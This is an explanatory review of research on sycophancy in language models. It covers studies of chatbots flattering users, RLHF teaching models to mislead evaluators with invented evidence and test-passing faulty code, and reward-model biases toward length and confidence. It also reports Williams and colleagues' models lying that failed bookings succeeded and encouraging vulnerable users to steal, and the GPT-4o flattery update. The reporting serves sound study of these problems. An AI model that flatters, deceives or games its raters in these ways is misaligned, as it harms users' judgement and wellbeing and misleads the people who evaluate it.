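### What flattery does to people's judgement

Researchers can check a chatbot's answers to factual questions, but people also ask for personal advice, such as whether they treated a friend badly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied such advice in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They call the tendency to affirm users' actions and self-image "social sycophancy".

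The researchers tested 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek, and reported that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The paper's chart shows this difference in percentage points. For general requests for advice, humans affirmed users in 39% of cases and the models in almost 90%, more than twice as often. The models' rate excludes answers that took no clear side, which made up about seven in ten of a typical model's answers.

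The researchers also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum whose members judge whether the writer behaved badly, and chose only posts where the forum had decided against the writer. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average, ranging from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. When statements described harmful conduct, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models supported the writer in an average of 47% of the answers that took a side.

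Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how affirmation affects people. In the first two, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a dispute where most people would judge them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed or challenged them.

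People who received the sycophantic replies were more convinced they were right, by 1.0 to 2.0 points on a seven-point scale. They were also 10 to 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, and this effect was smallest in the conversations about real conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read sycophantic ones. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

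Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Making the tone neutral instead of warm did not weaken the effect on their judgement, nor did telling them that the reply came from an AI. The effect was stronger among participants who considered the adviser objective.

These results come close to demonstrating a bias, because approval rose while judgement apparently got worse. The evidence is strongest for the imagined disputes, where participants' judgement can be compared with a broad consensus. In the real conflicts, some participants may have been right. The experiments also had no neutral reply for comparison, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference could therefore come from criticism making people more contrite. The experiments also measured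 whether people intended to apologise minutes after a chat, not whether they did.

Cheng and colleagues did not compare the models before and after preference training, so their study does not show where the sycophancy came from. They think optimizing for immediate satisfaction has probably already pushed models towards appeasement. Their experiments support part of this explanation by showing that users would reward more appeasing models.

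### The argument over the human baseline

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University responded in *Science* in July 2026 with the letter *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Meng agreed that sycophancy is a predictable by-product of training on user preferences but questioned the comparison with humans. Meng argued that highly rated comments from strangers online may not reflect how people behave in real social life, where they also flatter one another (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Meng also warned that a less sycophantic chatbot might seem less empathetic and attract fewer users.

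In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues accepted that no single human baseline is right, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They had chosen judges with no stake in the dispute because many users expect an AI to be neutral. Ratings from paid online workers gave similar results. Cheng and colleagues left open whether close friends would agree with the user more or less often than strangers do.

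Meng's objection applies to the claim that chatbots flatter more than people do. It does little to weaken the experiments, which compared two kinds of chatbot reply. Participants were less willing to make amends after a sycophantic reply than after a critical one, and that result would stand even if friends flatter as much as chatbots do.

The experiments covered only brief conversations, so they may understate the effect of long use. Dana Calacci, a researcher at Pennsylvania State University who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer someone talks to a model (*AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*).

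### How sycophantic models were in late 2026

Recent models now rarely fail the simplest tests of sycophancy. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tested four of them on short prompts, such as questions with a false premise and objections to a correct answer. The rate of sycophancy was zero in 22 of 24 combinations of model, prompt type and method. But when the study gave one of the models, Claude Haiku 4.5, ten open-ended requests for advice, it validated the user in 80% of its ordinary answers, compared with 30% for humans. Ten prompts are too few for a reliable rate, but the contrast fits the difference between factual and social sycophancy.

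Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 14 models single messages designed to invite unwarranted agreement. Without any information about the user, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user raised the rate for every model, by 7 percentage points on average and by 21 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. Chatbots that remember their users may therefore flatter them more, even without further training. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that results can differ between a chatbot's own website or app and the programming interface that developers use, so a test of one may not apply to the other.

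Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight newer models in September 2026. A language model played a user who kept pressing for a preferred answer over five messages, and another judged the whole conversation. A tested model failed if, for example, it abandoned a sound position without new evidence or praised the user more than the facts supported. Expressing sympathy did not count as sycophancy. The table gives the failure rates for five of the models, with and without a prompt that the researchers wrote to encourage both accuracy and warmth.

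| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt for accuracy and warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 26.2% | not tested |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1% | 28.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 24.9% |

These rates don't represent everyday use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke sycophancy. They wrote two versions of each scenario, and if a DeepSeek model failed on only one, they kept that one. About two thirds of the failures were mild, such as a single flattering clause that did not change the recommendation. Still, 94% of the failures came after the first reply, so tests that use a single message would miss most of them.

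A simpler prompt that told the models only to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy further, to 3.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 7.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also made the models colder. In a separate set of conversations, Gemini ignored or misrepresented what users had shared about their feelings and circumstances 41.8% of the time, up from 5.5%. The prompt for accuracy and warmth avoided this problem, but Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned it against their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

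## How models learn to make wrong answers look right

An answer can win a rater's approval by looking correct, even if it doesn't agree with the rater's views. Raters short of time often can't check an answer, so they judge it by features they can see at a glance, such as length, a confident tone, tidy lists or technical vocabulary. A model trained on their ratings can learn to add these features instead of getting the answer right.

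### More approval, no more correct answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether models learn to make wrong answers look right in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used two tasks with known right answers so they could compare what people approved with what was correct.

In the reading task, a model answered a question about a long story by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. The 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, could consult the story and had three minutes to decide whether the model was right. The stories average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. In the programming task, a model wrote Python programs to solve difficult problems, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, during which they could write and run their own tests. In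 both tasks, evaluators earned more money for correct judgements.

Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, once with a reward model that imitated people's judgements of similar arguments and once with a reward model that had learned general preferences from votes on Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for the programming task. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers instead rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests, 34 on average.

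| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong answers approved before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers approved after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Mistaken judgements before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Mistaken judgements after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

Approval rose in all three set-ups, while correctness barely improved. With the general reward model, correctness fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that accepts the result without questioning it. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose by 24.1 points in the reading task with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points in programming. Wen and colleagues calculated these shares only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after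 training, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the rise. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up less accurate than random guessing.

Carelessness doesn't explain the results either. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

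### What the misleading answers looked like

Before training, the reading model already invented evidence, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant, and its arguments sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other. After training, it kept to one side and invented more convincing evidence. On a question about open-access publishing, it backed the wrong answer with made-up statistics, and an evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. It also picked out real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer, and its reasoning errors became subtler.

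The trained programming model wrote incorrect programs that passed every test the evaluators thought of, usually three to five. It also made fewer of the obvious errors that evaluators usually looked for first. Its code was harder to read, with fewer functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on their tests. In one case, its program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clear structure made the mistake easy to find.

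Nobody had asked the model to use these tactics. A detector based on a model's internal activity had worked on a deliberately sabotaged model, but it did little better than chance on this one.

### The story the model never saw

Two years later, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the code for the reading experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they reported that during training the model saw only about the first tenth of a typical story, and the reward model saw none of it. They asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to settle the questions, and it judged that 86 to 88% did not. The model could therefore seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model could not have recognised it. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model ended up choosing the same letter about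 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and changed the prompts, partly to let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the story therefore accounts for most of the gain in accuracy, and the original decline seems to have depended on the older model or its prompts.

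Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information by design, because real evaluators cannot check long texts either. Chandna and colleagues object that they never mention this in the paper. An appendix table does show that the reward model's inputs left out the story, but few readers would have noticed, and the table doesn't show that the model being trained saw a shortened version.

The evaluators could read the whole story and still approved more wrong answers after the model was trained. That finding holds despite the critique, but it is better read as evidence that a model learns to be persuasive when it cannot find the right answer and is trained on a score that cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This could easily happen wherever a task is too hard for both the model and its raters, but the experiment gives little indication of how often ordinary RLHF creates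 these conditions.

The programming result is less affected. The training software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this task. Rewarding a model for passing two easy tests also strongly encourages it to write programs that pass only easy tests. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because it matched their evaluators' judgements almost as well as the evaluators matched one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

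It is unclear whether the result holds for newer models. The rerun with Llama 3.1, itself a 2024 model, covered only one of the three set-ups and used no human evaluators.

### Length

There is evidence for each of the surface signs that raters rely on, and the most detailed is for length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained models on three sets of preferences. With the set of human ratings, from a question-answering project called WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens during RLHF. When the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. The share was 53% for the set based on upvotes from a technical forum and 27% for the set based on comparisons generated by a language model.

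In the WebGPT data, raters had only a mild preference for length, choosing the longer answer 55.7% of the time. But among answers to the same question, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The model learned to favor length more easily than it learned whatever else the raters valued. Singhal and colleagues found that it learned little from most comparisons, and that the longer answer had won in most of those it learned confidently.

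In another experiment, researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length, up to a target. Language models acting as judges preferred the resulting model's answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. These judges may share the preference for length. The answers also grew to only 118 tokens on average, so the training probably changed more than their length.

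Developers have since tried to remove reward models' preference for longer answers, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had five reward models choose between right and wrong answers to school mathematics problems, and made some of the right answers longer without changing the result. An older reward model picked the right answer more often when that answer was longer. Several newer ones, trained on data selected to remove the preference for length, picked the right answer less often when it was longer.

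### Confidence

Confident wording can keep reviewers from noticing errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had models answer the same requests either cautiously or assertively, asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors, and carefully checked a sample of the answers themselves. Crowdworkers missed errors in general, but they missed more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They also marked more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer.

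Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers' ratings of an answer's overall quality correlated with how assertive it seemed (0.68), though good answers may seem more assertive because they are good. Llama 2, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human preference data, was more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that training on human preferences makes models more assertive, since the models differed in many other ways.

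Comparing stages of training gives better evidence that RLHF changes how models express doubt. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that base versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the versions trained with RLHF expressed certainty more often. For GPT-3, they also tested an intermediate version, trained on example answers but not with RLHF, and it still resembled the base version.

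The cause seems to be raters' dislike of doubt more than any preference for certainty. In four sets of preference data, raters chose hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones, and they slightly preferred plain answers to emphatic ones. A reward model trained on these data gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. A model that learns from such scores will mostly leave out its doubts without claiming to be certain.

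Leaving out expressions of doubt is enough to mislead people. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 participants decided whether to rely on an AI's answers to hard questions about capital cities or look them up. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones, but looked up about 90% of the hedged answers. Another version told participants after each round whether they had been right. When the AI gave some confident wrong answers early on, participants relied on these 73% of the time. Even after the AI's wording became reliable, they judged correctly only 86% of the time, compared with 98% for participants whose AI had at first hedged too much.

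Reward models' preference for confident answers has outlasted their preference for long ones. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reported that reward models gave higher scores to answers that stated high confidence, regardless of their quality. In the 2026 audit, all five reward models scored a plainly stated wrong answer above the same answer with a hedge. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to right answers made the reward models pick them less often, lowering accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Fein and colleagues reduced this bias by removing a single pattern from a reward model's internal activity, but the same method did not work well for sycophancy.

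### Lists, jargon and vagueness

Some of these preferences come from people, while others come mainly from the reward model. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) separated the two by rewriting answers so that, as far as possible, only one feature changed. For example, they turned a sentence about the benefits of exercise into a numbered list, or replaced "healthy blood pressure" with "hemodynamic homeostasis". For each feature, they then compared reward models' choices on 100 pairs of answers with the majority choice of three people on each pair.

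Human raters preferred answers with lists, and reward models scored them higher. In the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers contained a list, raters chose that answer 65.5% of the time. In the rewriting test, the reward models disagreed with the human majority about lists in about 15% of cases. A model that learns to put everything in bullet points is therefore responding to a real human preference.

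For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's more than half the time, because the models scored both traits much more favorably than people did. Raters in the training data chose the more technical answer 54.4% of the time, and the reward models seem to have exaggerated this slight preference for jargon. Jargon may have appeared more often in answers that were better for other reasons. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements may do well because they are harder to prove wrong.

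Five features of answers (length, lists, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user) had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and 0.36 with the reward models' choices. A chatbot that becomes vaguer during RLHF may therefore be exploiting an error in its reward model rather than a bias in its readers, who would have preferred the specific answer. Further training on examples that penalised these features brought the reward models closer to people's preferences on vagueness and jargon, but moved them slightly further away on lists and agreement with the user.

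### Public votes and the Llama 4 dispute

Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by its visitors' votes, provides a test with real users. In August 2024, its operators recalculated the ranking to control for style. The usual method gives each model a strength score, and the difference between two models' scores determines the odds that one beats the other. The new method added terms for differences in the length of the responses and in their number of headings, lists and bold phrases.

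Suppose one model beats another 57% of the time, but its answers are always longer. If the models were equally strong, the longer answers would still win 55% of the time. After removing the length effect from the odds, the first model's expected win rate is about 52%.

The correction changed the rankings considerably. GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length mattered far more than formatting. But the correction does not separate padding from useful detail, so it also discounts answers that were longer because they were more thorough.

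The following April, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score that put it second on the leaderboard. The score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, which tended to write long, chatty answers full of emoji. The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters, and they published more than 2,000 of its contests. When the version that people could download joined the leaderboard, it ranked 32nd.

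The gap suggests that a developer can gain a great deal by tuning a model for votes. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from style alone, because Meta did not publish everything that differed between the two versions. A vote for a friendlier answer also doesn't necessarily reflect a bias, since some visitors may have wanted friendliness.

### When a shortcut stops working

Judging answers by surface signs is often reasonable. Singhal and colleagues accept that longer answers may be more informative. When Hosking and colleagues checked answers themselves, they found fewer factual errors in the ones written in complex language. Zhou and colleagues tested models on questions where guessing would be right 25% of the time. The models were right 53% of the time when they expressed certainty and 32% when they expressed doubt. Confidence was therefore a useful sign of accuracy, although almost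 half of the confident answers were wrong.

Judging an answer by signs of quality stops working once training produces those signs without the quality. The preference for assertive answers is the strongest example of an exploited bias, because assertiveness makes mistakes harder to find, even for people looking for them. The preference for lists is the weakest example, since lists often do make an answer easier to read and these studies don't show that they make readers less accurate.

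### Training on answers that can be checked

Rewarding correctness directly removes much of the incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues also trained their models on the known right answers and on the full set of tests. Correctness improved, and the share of wrong answers that people approved rose much less than under the original rewards. This supports their claim that the flawed score caused most of the problem.

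However, people's approval of the models rose only slightly in one task and fell in the other. The reading model had learned to choose the right option but not to explain its choice well, and evaluators often said they were unsure. A company choosing between the models by approval alone would have picked the misleading one.

The check also has to be thorough. The automatic, objective reward for passing two easy tests still produced programs that passed easy tests and failed the rest. Many requests, such as those for advice or an essay, have no answer key, so developers who train on them still depend on someone's judgement of what looks good.

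## What happens when chatbots are trained on their users' ratings

Developers have traditionally paid people to rate a chatbot's answers according to written guidelines. The chatbot's own users are the cheapest raters, since they press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button for free. They may also seem the right people to judge the answers, because the chatbot is there to serve them. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a paper from Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that paid raters' judgements may not match everyday users' priorities.

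But users have weaknesses as judges that paid raters mostly lack. A user who asks about their own quarrel has a personal stake in the answer, which a paid rater does not. Users can also rate advice before they know whether it was any good. Some are in distress or depend on the chatbot, and they may welcome encouragement that would alarm a calmer reader.

Training on users' ratings could also teach a chatbot different tactics for different people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model generally has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tactics that work on raters on average. Users, however, reveal a good deal about themselves in their messages, and some chatbots retain information from earlier conversations.

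### Four kinds of conversation

Williams and colleagues tested this with simulated users. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already gone through safety training, and retrained it in repeated rounds.

In each round, the model talks to many simulated users, played by a second language model that also rates the answers from 1 to 10. The researchers keep the top and bottom sixteenths of the conversations (ten each out of 160) and treat them as having earned a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down, respectively. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like those in the top group and less likely to write answers like those in the bottom group, and the updated model starts the next round. The model is never instructed to manipulate anyone. New tactics can arise only from random variation in its answers, which training then reinforces or discourages based on the ratings.

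The researchers picked four situations in which they expected trouble.

| Setting | What the user brings | What earns a high rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A strong wish to do something harmful, such as gamble, drink or steal | Support for the wish | To encourage the user, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | A request for a flight, room, table or event ticket, which the booking tool fails to complete | Not mentioning the failure | To lie that the booking had worked, talk the user out of it, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
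| Advice on harmful acts | Doubts about trying something harmful, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after going ahead | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics | A question that reveals the user's opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. The original model had behaved well, apart from some of its advice on harmful acts and a tendency to agree with users about politics. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit wondered about taking medication from work and selling it to buy more tickets. The trained model called her plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice.

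Only some of these tactics exploit a cognitive bias. In the therapy and politics settings, the model exploits people's liking for agreement. In the advice setting, it exploits short-sightedness, because users rate the advice before the harm arrives. The lie about the booking works without a bias, because users cannot see the error message and even a perfectly rational person would be pleased to hear that the booking had gone through.

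Williams and colleagues got similar results with three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters. They also tried training over conversations of up to ten turns, which in theory should reward manipulation that builds over several turns. The longer training conversations did not make the models significantly more harmful, but the training was unstable and may have worked badly.

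### How a model singles out susceptible users

Most people with a gambling problem would probably not approve of a therapist who told them to keep gambling, so Williams and colleagues divided the simulated therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users rated harmful encouragement highly, and their profiles suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The other users preferred sound advice, and their profiles suggested independence.

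Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while advising everyone else properly. To see why training favours this, suppose gameable users rate harmful encouragement 9 and sound advice 4, while other users rate them 2 and 8 (these ratings are invented). The model then gets the highest ratings by giving harmful encouragement to gameable users and sound advice to everyone else.

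- A model that always gives sound advice earns an average of 7.92.
- A model that always gives harmful encouragement earns 2.14.
- A model that gives each group what it likes earns 8.02.

The third policy is best for the optimizer, but it beats honest advice by only a tenth of a point. A company tracking its average rating would hardly notice the change, even though every gameable user would be getting harmful advice.

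The tactic raises ratings because the model can distinguish the two groups. If a user's group is uncertain and the invented ratings stay the same, harmful encouragement raises the expected rating only when the estimated probability that the user is gameable is above 6/11, or about 55%.

The researchers worried that calling users gullible in their profiles had made the task too easy, so they tried other cues, with half of the users gameable. In one version, the groups differed only in their favourite colour, and the model learned to target people who liked red. It did so faster than with people described as gullible, possibly because that description had at first made it more careful. In another version, the opening messages were identical, so the model could learn about a user only from the conversation that followed. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20%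 of conversations with other users.

A model can therefore target vulnerable people without any concept of vulnerability, by using any trait that tends to accompany high ratings for harmful answers.

Williams and colleagues also let a trained model write out its reasoning privately before it answered. The reasoning almost always justified the harmful answer as good for the user, and sometimes expressed a willingness to deceive people for their own benefit. Openly harmful motives were rare. Williams and colleagues compare this with motivated reasoning, in which people construct justifications for what they already want to do. They do not treat it as firm evidence of intent, because a model's written reasoning may differ from the process that produces its answer.

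### Safeguards that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues tried to reduce the harm while still training on user ratings. They first mixed ordinary safety data into every round of training, but this reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the total. The added data improved the models' scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, but those tests had often failed to detect the harm in the first place.

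They then used GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried four versions of this filter, including one that scored harm on a five-point scale and one that used the rejected answers as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting.

In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is harder to detect than a made-up booking, which users can eventually discover, because they may never learn why the assistant raised doubts about the trip. The filter missed much of this behavior, even though its instructions specified that users could not see the booking tool and that hiding an error from them was deceptive.

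For therapy talk and politics, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

### What simulated users cannot show

No real person took part in these experiments. The experiments show that if some users reward harmful answers and something in the conversation distinguishes those users from others, a simple training method can teach a model to identify and exploit them. Williams and colleagues built both conditions into the simulation. They concede that parts of it were unrealistic, since the booking tool always failed and harmful choices led to pleasant experiences. They aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge and did not estimate how often it does.

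The share of real users who would reward harmful encouragement is unknown. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of ChatGPT users, equivalent to 560,000 people. It also mentions studies suggesting that 5 to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. These figures give some sense of scale, and the 2% in the simulation lies between them, but neither measures how people rate a chatbot that encourages them.

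Real ratings are also much rarer than those in the simulation, where every answer received a score. Han and colleagues studied heart reactions on Meta's chatbot and found that users gave them to about one message in a thousand. If 2% of a million messages went to gameable users who reacted at that rate, the company would get about 20 hearts from them. A large company could collect many more over time, but the signal would be far weaker than in the simulation. Companies also combine user ratings with other rewards, which may penalise the same tactics.

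### What Meta's chatbot learned from hearts

Han and colleagues tested training on real users' ratings, but they used a milder signal and did not look for manipulation. Meta AI users could press and hold a message to give it a heart. The researchers chose this reaction partly because new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to use the chatbot the following week.

The researchers trained a reward model on a million answers to predict which answers users would give a heart. They then trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. All three received the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but the reward for predicted hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They randomly assigned real users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

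| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% relative increase amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The largest gains came in role-play, companionship, and conversations about relationships. The trained models sounded more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but the length of their answers barely changed.

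They also learned to say goodbye too soon. Users often gave a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had typed gibberish. It had learned the correlation between goodbyes and hearts, but the study doesn't show that the goodbyes themselves earned any hearts. This behavior looks more like exploitation of a flawed reward model than of a human bias.

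These habits grew stronger as hearts got more weight in training, which is good evidence that the models learned them from the ratings. It is less clear that the habits harmed anyone. Many people like a cheerful chatbot, and the fall in helpfulness is a reward model's estimate, not a measurement of how users fared. More worryingly, the reward model trained on hearts sometimes marked down justified refusals, because people seldom give hearts to a chatbot that turns them down. Han and colleagues had little success filtering such cases out of the data, and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract them.

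### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users quickly complained of excessive praise. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the model even described a café serving soggy cereal, which one user had proposed as a joke, as having potential. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions. On 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring an earlier version.

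OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update, it added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it already used this kind of feedback to shape its models. Neither statement explains how the added reward differed from the earlier use.

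OpenAI is less certain about the cause, but it "believes" that the update's changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the shift. The update also included changes involving memory and fresher data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so generally.

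A small change in the balance between rewards could have a large effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flattering answer loses 0.2 points on the primary reward but gains 0.3 on the reward based on users' thumbs ratings. If the thumbs reward is weighted at 0.5, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.05 points, so training discourages it. At a weight of 0.8, flattery raises the total by 0.04 points, so training encourages it. OpenAI has not published the weights it uses.

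OpenAI has also not compared this update publicly with an otherwise identical one without the thumbs reward, which would show whether that reward caused the change. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) argues that sycophancy arises mainly before preference training, when models learn from general text and from example answers. The paper adds that blaming users' preferences distracts from developers' decisions. The thumbs reward could still have been a cause of the change in April, because a signal can amplify a tendency it did not create, as the mathematics of RLHF predicts. But each GPT-4o update also involved new training after the initial stage, and new example answers could have contributed too.

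### How OpenAI chose the version it released

Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests the company required before a release measured sycophancy, and it decided to trust the users.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that engineers narrowed many candidate versions down to a few that scored well on intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in A/B tests, users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. Staff set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy, and the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that it too readily prolonged conversations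 and validated users in extravagant language, but the company released it anyway.

On this account, training on ratings appears to have made the model more flattering, and an A/B test, which is a second form of optimization, then picked a flattering version from among the candidates. A test based on approval is a poor check for flattery, because a model that has learned to flatter will tend to pass it. People still made the final decision, after colleagues had warned them.

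The same investigation reports that teams at OpenAI later identified the cause as too much weight on conversations that users had liked. This is firmer than the company's public wording, but it is a secondhand account of an internal finding. The Wall Street Journal, in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4o heavily on users' choices between pairs of answers. According to the article, prerelease versions trained this way improved little on internal tests of abilities such as science and reasoning. That would fit a model that had become more likeable without becoming more capable, though the article does not tie this result specifically to the April update.

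OpenAI rolled ChatGPT back to GG, a version from March that was still not candid. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The company did not want to go back further and lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases cannot be attributed to the thumbs reward added in April, because HH was the default for only a few days, the cases span several months, and at least one of the most serious began before HH was released. But they do show that some people who rate a chatbot are in the kind of danger that Williams and colleagues simulated.

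Users also disagreed about what they wanted. Those in the A/B tests liked HH, while the most vocal users hated it. When OpenAI prepared to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, roughly 100,000 people, or 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, still chose it every day, according to Fortune (2026). Some of them protested that its successor did not understand them the same way. They might have stayed loyal because they preferred GPT-4o on reflection or because it flattered them, and it is impossible to tell which from a thumbs-up.

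OpenAI's internal records could settle much of this. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed the company for documents on subjects including sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

### False beliefs in Claude conversations

Complaints and press reports cannot show how common such conversations are. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) estimated their frequency for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, using 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Anthropic, which gave them access that outsiders lack. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models read and rate the conversations. On a four-step scale, the models' ratings were within one step of human ratings more than 95% of the time.

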